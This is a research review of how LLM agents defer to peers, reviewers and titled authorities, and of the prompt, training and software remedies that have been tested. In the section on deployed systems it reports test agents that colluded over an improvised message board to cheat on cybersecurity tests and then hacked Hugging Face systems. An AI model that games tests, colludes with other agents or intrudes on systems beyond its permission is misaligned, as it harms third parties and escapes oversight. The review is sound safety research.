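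The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved almost entirely towards the more cautious figure. The others mostly moved in whichever direction the challenger pushed. Sonnet 5.5 lowered its estimate by 20 points, or $220,000 in the example, when a partner challenged it, but hardly changed it when an associate did.

Wang expected agents to favor colleagues over outsiders, but the outside reviewer influenced them about as much as the fellow associate did, and sometimes more. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one. That is plausible, but the CFO is also the only challenger who isn't an auditor, so the models may have been responding to expertise instead. Testing a disinterested accountant from another industry as a challenger would help separate the two explanations.

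The CFO's two challenges also deserve different treatment. A client gains from a smaller allowance, so a client's claim that the allowance is too low is usually more credible than a claim that it is too high. Most of the models ignored both challenges. Gemma with reasoning accepted only the claim that the allowance was too low, but a rise of 71 points is hard to justify on a bare assertion.

The cases have no correct answer, so the study can't separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones. An experienced partner's opinion could be good evidence, but the prompt didn't include how often the partner was right.

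### Offers of promotion and employment

Some messages added an inducement. The partner mentioned that the agent was the front runner for promotion, or the CFO mentioned a job opening and praised the agent's work. Wang compared these with messages that added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a meeting room.

The agents moved less when the message included an inducement. Sonnet 5.5 moved 25 points towards the partner's position after the plain message, 10 after the message with the irrelevant sentence and 2 after the promotion hint. Across all settings, inducements reduced movement by about 6 points compared with irrelevant sentences. After the CFO's job hint, average movement was no more than 2 points in any setting.

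Many agents also reported the hint. Opus 5.5 always called the client's job hint a threat to its independence and escalated the matter in 97% of trials, but it never described the partner's promotion hint as such a threat. Professional rules for auditors make a similar distinction, since they list employment with a client as a threat.

The flattery in both hints, rather than the inducement itself, may explain the drop in movement. An earlier version of the partner's irrelevant sentence, which implied approval of the agent's work, also made agents hold their estimates. Compared with that sentence, the inducements reduced movement significantly in only four settings.

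### How two checks become one

Agents that revised their estimates mentioned the challenger in only a minority of their stated reasons, though Wang doesn't give the exact share. Most often they reworked the figure from the case materials, as though they had changed their minds independently. The response format allowed only one or two sentences of explanation, so agents that left out the challenger may not have been hiding its influence. When Hu and Qu asked models to explain their harmful revisions, the models also gave reasons about the subject matter.

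Wang argues that an agent undermines human review when it adopts the reviewer's unsupported opinion. A company has a person check an agent's work because two separate judgments should catch more errors than one. If the agent defers, only the reviewer's judgment is left, but the file shows two parties in agreement and a new set of reasons.

Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss 20% of misstated balances, independently of each other. Together they miss only 4%. If the agent withdraws its objection whenever the reviewer disagrees, the full 20% that the reviewer misses get through.

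That loss applies mainly to agents that will move towards management's figure, such as Haiku 5.5, Gemma and, when a partner is asking, Sonnet 5.5. For the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5, the more likely problem is unnecessary caution. These models may raise a figure that a reviewer wrongly calls too low and keep one that a reviewer correctly calls too high.

Wang expects the same problem when agents review each other, since two agents could converge through deference and leave a record of agreement. The experiment didn't include such a pair or test Wang's proposed rule that an agent should revise only when it receives new evidence.

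### AgentReview and later simulations of peer review

*AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) was an early simulation of the whole peer-review process. Agents played three reviewers, the authors and an area chair for 523 real ICLR submissions. Prompts made some reviewers irresponsible, malicious or poorly informed, and gave area chairs different styles.

The best-known result from Jin and colleagues' paper is that the standard deviation of reviewers' ratings fell by 27% after discussion, from 0.224 to 0.163, which is only 0.06 points on a ten-point scale. Another table in the paper gives the same average ratings but standard deviations of 0.623 and 0.555, a fall of 11%. The reviewers also read the rebuttal to their reviews before revising their ratings, and the study did not test the effect of reading it without discussion. The ratings may therefore have converged because of shared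 information as well as conformity.

An area chair told to rely heavily on its reviewers and one told to balance all the evidence each made the same decision as an ordinary chair on 82% of papers. An authoritarian chair agreed with the ordinary one on 69%. Two chairs that each accepted a random 32% of papers would agree on about 56%.

Jin and colleagues also told reviewers that some papers had renowned authors. When all three reviewers had this information for 10% of the papers, 27.7% of decisions changed. Because the acceptance rate was fixed, each paper accepted for its famous author could displace only one other, which would change decisions on about 20% of papers at most. Some of the reported effect is therefore probably ordinary variation between runs.

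Later work supports the general concern about prestige. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) finds that language-model reviewers favor authors from highly ranked institutions and give higher ratings to senior authors and those with stronger publication records. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a different bias, towards papers that language models wrote.

Language models have begun to influence real reviews. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after receiving feedback from a model. These reviewers were human, and improving a review in response to useful feedback isn't a failure.

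### Stakes, memory and adversaries

Institutional simulations can reveal failures that multiple-choice questions miss. For example, an agent writing a committee report may reach a sensible conclusion but present a witness's provisional finding as established fact. Agents also have to find the relevant evidence in long documents, as they would at work. Because each role has duties, researchers can check both whether an agent changed its answer and whether it did its job.

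A drawback of these simulations is that the right answer is often unclear. ICLR's decision, an audit team's expectation and an ordinary area chair's verdict are only reference points, whereas in a question-answering experiment researchers can usually tell which revisions were harmful.

The stakes are also fictional. A real judge can face an appeal and a real auditor can lose a license, but nothing happens to an agent whichever figure it gives. It may respond to a promotion hint because such hints matter in human writing. It could behave differently if its decision had real effects and it had reason to believe that.

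Most of these agents also start every case with no memory of earlier ones. A human chair learns over the years which reviewers are careful, and applying Bayes' rule requires that track record. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) begins to address this by giving reviewer agents a memory that carries over between rounds, while the area chair rates their work.

The adversaries in the court simulation were weak. The planted error contradicted a document in the judge's folder, and the lawyers couldn't adapt if the judge noticed. A capable opponent would choose a claim that is hard to check. *CABAL* (2026) comes closer to such an opponent by simulating reviewers who collude when bidding for papers to review.

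Anthropic tested agents on a simple task that combined memory with an adversary. Each agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agents that a scout might be unreliable, but they could discover it because the scouts' reports overlapped. As Anthropic raised the rate of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

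### Evidence from deployed systems

Almost all the evidence about deference between agents still comes from experiments. The best-documented real event involved agents that OpenAI was testing, not agents in use by customers. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but in July 2026 many used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on cybersecurity tests, and some went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

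*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes an agent that cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents' direction made them more likely to defer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that the company will use new training environments to teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

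Conformity contributed to a harmful action that nobody had scripted in this incident, but it is unclear how much. Anderson notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have been an excuse. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks. Nobody has reported how the same agents would have behaved without the messages.

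Cases from ordinary use are less relevant. Anderson recounts an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks for other Claude agents. Those agents followed instructions rather than abandoning a judgment because a peer seemed confident or senior. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes a security incident in March 2026 that happened after a human employee, rather than another agent, acted on an agent's wrong advice.

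Deference could be common in deployed systems without producing reports like these. A log shows that a reviewing agent changed its verdict after another agent's message, but not whether it would have done so without the message, and the agent's stated reasons are often not enough to tell. Companies that keep full logs could find out by rerunning such cases several times, removing the message in some runs and only the sender's title in others.

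## Tests of prompts, reasoning and training as remedies

A remedy for deference needs two scores, the harmful revision it prevents and the beneficial revision it costs. Suppose it lowers harmful revision by *H* points when the peers are unanimously wrong, and beneficial revision by *B* points when they are unanimously right. If the agent alone is right on a share *c* of questions, and unanimous peers are right on a share *p*, the remedy changes accuracy by

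*c*(1 − *p*)*H* − (1 − *c*)*pB* percentage points.

This treats the peers as equally reliable whether or not the agent is right, which is a simplification.

### Reasoning and reflection prompts

Qu and colleagues tested two prompts on their four open models from 2024. One told the model to think step by step and briefly explain its reasoning before each of its two answers. The other came after the second answer and asked the model to reflect on the whole conversation, then keep or change that answer. The last two columns of the table, calculated with the formula above, give the share of unanimous groups that must be right before the prompt does more harm than good.

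| Prompt | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, all right | Break-even *p*, agent right 50% of the time | Break-even *p*, agent right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 52.7% | | |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% | 58% | 80% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% | 54% | 78% |

An agent that is right half the time would gain from reflection only if unanimous groups were wrong at least 46% of the time, a higher error rate than most designers would want.

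The figures for step-by-step reasoning are harder to interpret, because the models also reasoned before their first answer. When all the peers were right, the share of wrong answers that the model kept rose from 27% to 50% with reasoning. Reasoning may have already removed the easier mistakes, leaving ones that were harder for peers to correct. Qu and colleagues suggest another cause, that the model rereads its own reasoning before answering again and sticks to it. Reasoning also failed to reduce harmful revision when the peers were split. The share of those harmful revisions that ended on a wrong option no peer had chosen rose from 16% to 23%, so copying peers does not explain all of them.

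Reflection mostly sent the model back to its first answer. Across all the conditions without titles, it undid 48% of harmful revisions and 30% of beneficial ones. It was somewhat selective, but discarding that many useful corrections is a serious drawback in a safeguard.

### Reasoning against wrong majorities

Soffer and colleagues found that asking their 12 open models to write out their reasoning halved conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority and removed most of the effect of group labels.

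| Wrong majority | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| An outside group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Own group, with one correct outsider dissenting | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Outside group, with one correct dissenter from the model's own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

The gap between the model's own group and an outside group shrank from 9 to 2.5 points. Small differences remained for the arbitrary color labels, and a dissenter from the model's own group still helped the model resist outsiders.

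But every majority in this study was wrong, so a prompt telling the model to ignore everyone would have earned a perfect score. The proportional improvement is also close to that in the previous experiment, where reasoning cut harmful revision by 43%. Reasoning helped in both studies, but only Qu and colleagues measured its downside.

### Six remedies on 23 models

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, testing six remedies on 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that its peers unanimously favored a different answer. *Resistance* is the share of right answers that the model kept when its peers were wrong, and *receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that it corrected when its peers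 were right. The table shows how five of the remedies changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| A persona meant to make the agent more independent | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
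| Change only for a reason the agent can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

Reflection, the sixth remedy, comes from earlier work by other researchers and showed the same trade-off. It lowered receptivity by about two points for each point of resistance it added. This loss is partly offset because the models answered about three quarters of the MMLU questions correctly on their own, so they had more right answers to protect than wrong ones to correct. Even so, by the formula above, reflection would help on MMLU only if unanimous peers were wrong at least 39% of the time.

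Hussain and Nielbo wrote the fourth prompt to avoid this trade-off. It favored neither the majority nor the agent's first answer, but it still failed. They argue convincingly that a bare wrong answer looks the same to the agent as a bare right one. An instruction adds no information for telling them apart, so it can only make the agent more or less willing to change its answer.

Reasoning can add information when the agent can work out the answer. On 20 MMLU subjects where this is possible, mainly mathematics and physical sciences, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the other 37, which depend on recall, it changed neither by much. GPQA answers can also be derived, but these models got only 37% of the questions right, and reasoning doesn't help when the derivation is wrong.

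The receptivity gain is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. The study also had no condition in which the model reasoned without peers. Because the model gave its first answers without reasoning, it may have corrected its own mistakes once it worked through the problems, without help from the group. The gain in accuracy is still useful, but it may not come from better judgment of peers.

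The order of events may explain why reasoning did so much less harm here than in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. These models reasoned only after seeing the peers' answers, so they had no earlier argument to defend. Hussain and Nielbo nevertheless advise designers to have an agent derive its answer before it sees its peers' answers, which is closer to the order that made models less likely to change their answers.

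### Instructions to disregard rank

Vijjini and colleagues tried to control the effects of rank in their live conversations by defining the effect in the prompt and asking for a high degree of it, a low degree or none. The table compares success rates when the prompt had no such instruction with those when it asked for no effect.

| Model | Persuasion, from lower rank | Persuasion, from higher rank | Unsafe compliance, from lower rank | Unsafe compliance, from higher rank |
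|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% → 15.8% | 26.6% → 20.7% | 7.0% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 6.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% → 19.4% | 30.9% → 23.8% | 8.1% → 6.0% | 11.5% → 8.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% → 1.6% | 18.2% → 1.8% | 5.2% → 0.2% | 7.4% → 0.3% |

The paper describes the open models as staying within 1 or 2 points of their original rates, but in these figures the rates fall by up to 7 points.

The instruction made agents harder for anyone to persuade but did little to change the effect of rank. In Llama 3.1 8B, the higher-ranked persuader succeeded 30% more often than the lower-ranked one without the instruction and 31% more often with it. GPT-5 was persuaded so rarely that its remaining gap isn't meaningful. Refusing everybody is the right outcome for unsafe requests, but it may not be for persuasion, since some of the arguments may have deserved to succeed and the study didn't score their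 quality.

### Hiding which answer is whose

An ordinary debate prompt labels which earlier answer was the agent's own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed those labels. Five copies of one model answered a question, and each then read its own answer and one peer's. Because the agents were copies, neither answer deserved more weight on average.

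With the labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without them, it adopted the peer's answer in 51% and kept its own in 49%. Across five models and four benchmarks, the labels shifted agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations.

Hiding the labels gave a better trade-off than most of the prompts above. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it cut changes from right to wrong by 64% and changes from wrong to right by only 15%, relative to the original rates. In most of the other combinations, it also reduced harmful revisions proportionally more than beneficial ones.

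This seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' finding that models favored a response more when the prompt presented it as their own. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and found biases in opposite directions. The wording around the responses may explain the difference, since a prompt that asks an agent to consider its peers can make "peer" sound like a recommendation. Running both experiments with the same instructions would test this.

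Hiding agents' names has limits as a general remedy. Hu and Qu found that a wrong answer keeps much of its influence even when it is not attributed to a speaker. When agents differ in ability, hiding their identities also hides their track records, so anonymity best suits a group of identical copies.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

A better approach in principle is to make the signals between agents more informative. Models don't necessarily interpret confidence sensibly currently. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, on MMLU questions the model had got right, it switched to the answer of four wrong peers 19% of the time when they sounded certain and 23% of the time when they stated the answer plainly.

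In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence their peers report. They start from a simple model of debate in which each agent counts the answers it sees and adds the counts to its existing belief. If all the agents are alike and every answer counts equally, debate does not change the expected belief in the right answer. Weighting each answer by the peer's confidence raises that expected belief if confident answers are right more often.

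For example, suppose an agent's belief consists of 5 counts for A, the right answer, and 5 for B. It then sees two agents choose A with confidence 0.9 and three choose B with confidence 0.4. A ends up with 7 of 15 counts (47%) if each choice adds one count, but 6.8 of 13 (52%) if each choice is weighted by its confidence.

The training had three stages:

1. The researchers gave the model 5,000 examples of the required format. They set the confidence in each example by sampling several answers to the question and measuring how far they agreed.
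2. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring responses more likely, on 10,000 difficult questions. The confidence score was proportional to *z* ln *w* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *w*), where *w* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Finally, the model practiced revising. It read the question, its own previous answer, and the other agents' reasoning, answers and confidence. Its score combined the correctness of the new answer with the confidence score from stage 2, with correctness counting for more.

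The formula in stage 2 rewards an agent for stating its confidence honestly. An agent that is right 70% of the time scores −0.61 on average if it states 70%, and −0.76 if it states 90%. The questions had to be difficult because on easier ones the model was usually right and fully confident, which left too little variation in the scores to learn from.

In Stage 3, the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and printed only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by adding points for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". An agent earns these points for mentioning its peers, whether or not it uses their confidence well.

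Training did improve the confidence reports. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 26 points to 17 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. The chance that a model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 64% to 76% for Llama and from 58% to 75% for Qwen. The paper also reports Brier scores, a squared-error measure, but they are too low to be consistent with these figures.

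The next table shows accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, with five copies of a model debating for five rounds. For a "diverse start", the researchers sampled ten first answers and picked the five that differed most from one another.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
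| Same, with a diverse start | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Training without the confidence score, diverse start | 74.0% | 70.0% |

With confidence training, debate went from doing worse than a vote to doing slightly better. The last two rows show that the confidence score itself added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The rest of the improvement over ordinary debate came from practice at revising and from more varied first answers.

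When the trained and untrained Qwen agents started from the same first answers, the trained ones corrected more mistakes and also kept more right answers, which the prompts failed to achieve. But every agent in these debates was an honest copy with the same training. A peer that always reports 10 may more easily mislead an agent that has learned to trust that rating, and the study didn't include such a peer.

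Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, get some of this benefit without retraining the models. After two agents debate, software keeps each agent's first answer unless the debate raised that agent's confidence by more than a set amount, measured in log-odds. With a threshold of 1, for example, an agent that began at 60% would switch only if it ended above 80%. The software then combines the two agents' confidences and applies a discount for overlap in their evidence. If two agents agree at 80% each, their combined confidence would be 94% with independent evidence, but a discount of one half lowers it to 80%, the same as for one agent alone.

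Across 30 pairings of open models, this rule ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than ordinary debate did. Its accuracy was competitive with debate's, and it avoided debate's large losses on ambiguous tasks such as detecting an author's stance. The main results don't separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones.

### Choosing which peers an agent reads

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, control which answers reach each agent. Their method, DEAR, works between rounds of debate and leaves the language models unchanged. Software measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained network then decides, for every pair, whether one agent will read the other's response. A second network adjusts how random each agent's next answer will be. Both networks are trained on whether the group's final answer is right.

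| Model | Task | Ordinary debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 65.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question answering | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mathematics | 49.3% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Question answering | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Mathematics | 51.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question answering | 72.0% | 78.7% |

DEAR also used less text than ordinary debate, about a third as much for Qwen3-8B. CortexDebate, an earlier method that uses agents' confidence to limit who reads whom, did no better than ordinary debate in four of these six comparisons.

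It isn't obvious why DEAR works so well, since similarity between two answers doesn't show which is right. The network may learn something like a track record for each agent, because it can distinguish the agents, each has its own persona, and some personas may be right more often. Wu and colleagues did find that selective reading gave higher accuracy than letting every agent read every other or letting none read any. But they report only final accuracy, which doesn't show how many useful corrections the network blocked.

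*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but to train the language model itself to recognize reliable peers.

### Newer models and outside checks

Few of these tests used models from 2026. Wu and colleagues included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Hussain and Nielbo included a few recent open models but averaged their results with those of older ones. Xie and colleagues tested adding a list of duties to the prompts of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found a similar trade-off. The only results for confidence training are from two 2024 models, and the tests of rank instructions and anonymity used no model newer than GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, both from August 2025.

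Researchers recommend verification more than any other remedy, but it has the least evidence behind it. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent should check each option against the question before it revises its answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or calculation by an outside tool to help even when the model can't derive the answer itself. Neither group tested its proposal.

An agent would receive a tool's output as text, and Hu and Qu's test of a "retrieved reference" showed that models can trust such text too readily. A test should therefore include tools that sometimes fail, and count both how often the agent accepts a tool's errors and how often a tool keeps it from accepting a peer's. Limits on what a reviewing agent may overrule would not depend on the agent's judgment about which text to trust.

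## What a role assigned by prompt does and does not establish

A judge in a human court has a title, legal training, a duty to withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, and the power to make binding rulings. People can usually rely on the title because the rest comes with it. A prompt that tells a model it is a senior judge supplies only the title, and the rest has to come from other parts of the system.

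| | Where a human judge gets it | Where an agent would have to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A recorded appointment | A line in a prompt or message |
| Competence | Training and experience | The model, its tools and the information it can see |
| Independence from those it checks | Rules on conflicts of interest | A different model, or evidence the first agent lacked |
| Power to overrule | Law, which officials enforce | Software that applies or blocks its decision |

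The program chairs that followed vague majorities in simulated peer review had titles assigned by prompt, as did the audit associates that deferred to a partner.

### A title adds no knowledge

Telling a model that it is an expert changes its writing style more than its knowledge. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 role descriptions on six models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. When asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a role. When told it was a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

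The same study found that a "safety monitor" role helped with a different kind of task, refusing attempts to trick the model into harmful replies. The refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. A role prompt can have this effect because refusing more often takes caution rather than new facts.

Expert roles can also make answers look better informed than they are. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on five-point scales. With the best method of choosing a role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed. An agent that judges its peers by how expert they sound might therefore defer more to a peer with an expert role, even if it never sees the role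 label.

A prompt can make a model more competent if it includes useful information, such as a hospital's dosing rules, but that information would help an agent with no title just as much.

Over 90% of 1,309 system prompts set a role or identity, according to an analysis cited in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026), but an assigned role may not last. In the paper's own tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the models expressed an assigned occupation less and less over 30 turns. The role did affect the models' activations, which differed reliably even between a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, but this difference does not make a model good at legal work.

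### Anyone can write a title

A role prompt comes from the developer, whereas a title in a message may come from the sending agent, an attacker or a web page that the agent copied. Digital signatures can prove who sent a message, but *PCM* (2026) points out that they don't prove that its contents are true. For example, if one agent sends another a signed request to refund $120 on an order, the signature doesn't prove what the request says about the order. To let agents attach proof to their messages, the paper proposes a separate service, outside the agents' control, that records and signs their tool calls.

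Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. In its 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST, the US standards agency, asks what information an agent's identity should include and what would count as strong proof of that identity.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) tested how models respond to proof of authority. Each task involved an action, such as paying a $100 expense claim, and had two versions that looked identical to the model, one with a true claim and one with a false claim. When the message carried proof that its sender held delegated authority, the rate of acting on false claims rose by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 to 38 for Nemotron 3 Super. The rate of acting on true claims rose by similar amounts for both models.

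The models had no way to tell the true claims from the false ones, so relying more on an authorized sender could be sensible if such senders are usually right. But models don't respond consistently to information about the sender. When another set of tasks added a verified identity without any authority, Claude still never acted on a false claim, Llama 4 Maverick still did so 98% of the time, and Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero.

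### When a reviewer improves accuracy

A reviewer can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. If one agent answers a question and then reads a reviewer's comments, the final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *eh*) + (1 − *a*)*qb*.

- *a* is the first agent's accuracy.
- *e* is the chance that the reviewer wrongly objects to a right answer, and *h* is the chance that the agent then gives that answer up.
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer supplies the right answer when the agent is wrong, and *b* is the chance that the agent then adopts it.

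In an example with invented numbers, the agent is right 80% of the time, the reviewer gives the right answer for half of the agent's errors, and the agent accepts 60% of objections, whether they are right or wrong.

| Reviewer wrongly objects to | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of right answers | 77.6% | 6.0% | 83.6% |
| 12.5% of right answers | 74.0% | 6.0% | 80.0% |
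| 20% of right answers | 70.4% | 6.0% | 76.4% |

In the last row, a reviewer that can fix half of all errors still makes the system worse, because the agent has four right answers it could lose for every wrong one the reviewer could fix.

When the agent gives way equally often to right and wrong objections, the reviewer helps only if

*e* < *q*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

The limit gets stricter as the first agent improves. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would have to object to fewer than 2.6% of the agent's correct answers.

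A reviewer's title affects final accuracy by changing *h* and *b*. Suppose that calling the reviewer "senior" raises both from 60% to 90%. Final accuracy then rises from 83.6% to 85.4% with the careful reviewer in the first row, but falls from 76.4% to 74.6% with the careless one in the last. The title amplifies the reviewer's effect on accuracy, whether good or bad. An agent gains much more if it can tell good objections from bad ones. If it gave way to 60% of right objections but only 20% of wrong ones, the reviewer could object wrongly to as many as 37.5% of right answers before review lowered accuracy.

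### Measured reviewers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured most of these quantities. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three different models each reviewed the answers. A reviewer could accept an answer or reject it with a critique, and Gemini tried once more after a rejection.

| Reviewer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
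|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 35% | 85% | 3 | 9 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 56% | 0 | 12 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 4% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

All three models had the role of reviewer but performed it very differently. When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it caught the most errors but also rejected 18 correct answers. Those wrong rejections did little damage only because Gemini ignored 15 of them when it revised. If it had given up all 18 answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. If it had also acted on the nine sound rejections it ignored, and corrected those answers at its usual rate, accuracy would still have been only about 46%. A reviewer title that made Gemini more obedient could easily have turned its reviews from slightly helpful to seriously harmful.

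The sample is small. The 6-point gain from self-review is not statistically significant, nor is the difference in final accuracy between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which may partly explain its low rate of false objections.

### Independence

One might expect a model to be too lenient with its own answers, but Gemini was too harsh. The more general problem with a reviewer that resembles the first agent is that they may share blind spots. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows why more reviewers don't solve this. If the first agent is wrong in a share α of cases, and a share *c* of those errors fall in a blind spot common to every reviewer of a certain kind, then no number of such reviewers can reduce the error rate below

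α*c*.

If a model has a 20% error rate and 30% of its errors fall in a blind spot that its reviewers share, those reviewers cannot bring the error rate below 6%. Calling one of them an independent auditor does not change the blind spot. A different source of evidence, such as a tool, a human expert or a model with different training data, can shrink it.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives an example of new evidence in programming. A separate critic reads what an agent was asked to do and what it changed, then looks for cases the agent missed. In one task, the critic ran a test and found that a Python program wrote a minus sign where the required COBOL record format has none. The agent could run the test itself, so it didn't have to decide how far to trust the critic. Backing objections with tests the agent can run is the most promising way to make it accept right objections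 more often than wrong ones, because a mistaken critic will usually have no failing test to show. Asking the agent to recheck its own work improved accuracy only slightly for the extra cost.

### Who may overrule the agent

So far the first agent has decided whether to accept an objection. A designer can instead write a rule for when the reviewer's recommendation takes effect. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compares two rules:

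- Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation replaces the agent's choice whenever the software can read it.
- Under an *evidence gate*, it does so only if the reviewer correctly shows that the agent's choice breaks a fixed requirement and that the replacement meets it. Software checks this against the data for the task.

Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so the rule alone accounts for any difference in outcome.

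Each task had seven options, and the agent had to choose the best one that met a requirement. In the policy tasks, seven fictional parties each had a preferred position. The chosen policy had to be close enough to one protected party's position, and the best policy had the smallest total weighted distance from all seven parties' positions. In the portfolio tasks, the chosen set of public projects had to stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group, and the best set had the greatest public benefit.

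The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both open models from 2025. Each kind of task had 96 examples, and Ali planted three proposals for each task: the best option, an option that broke the requirement, and an option that met the requirement but wasn't the best. The table shows how broad override affected the proposals that met the requirement.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Best options replaced with worse ones | Lesser options replaced with the best one |
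|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 2.1% |
| Policy | Mistral-Small-24B | 88.5% | 6.3% |
| Portfolio | Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| Portfolio | Mistral-Small-24B | 40.6% | 87.5% |

Every figure in this table would be zero with the evidence gate, because the gate lets the reviewer change only proposals that break the requirement. On those proposals, reviewers found the best option as often under the gate as under broad override, except that Qwen found it 2.1 points less often on the portfolio tasks.

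Neither rule was better on every task, because the result depends on how good the first agent's proposals are. If all the proposals meet the requirement, the gate produces the best option more often on the policy tasks when at least 2.3% of proposals are already the best option (with Qwen as reviewer) or 6.6% (with Mistral). On the portfolio tasks, where the reviewers were much better at improving a proposal, the thresholds are 46% and 68%.

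Ali also had the models make their own proposals on the policy tasks. Qwen proposed the best option in 8 of 96 cases and Mistral in 4. When reviewing with broad override, Qwen corrected two proposals and spoiled seven, while Mistral corrected six and spoiled four. With the gate, Qwen corrected one, Mistral corrected none, and neither spoiled any. The gate enforced the requirement more reliably. Averaged over the three kinds of planted proposal, it raised the share of final choices that met the requirement by 1 to 28.5 points, depending on the model and the tasks.

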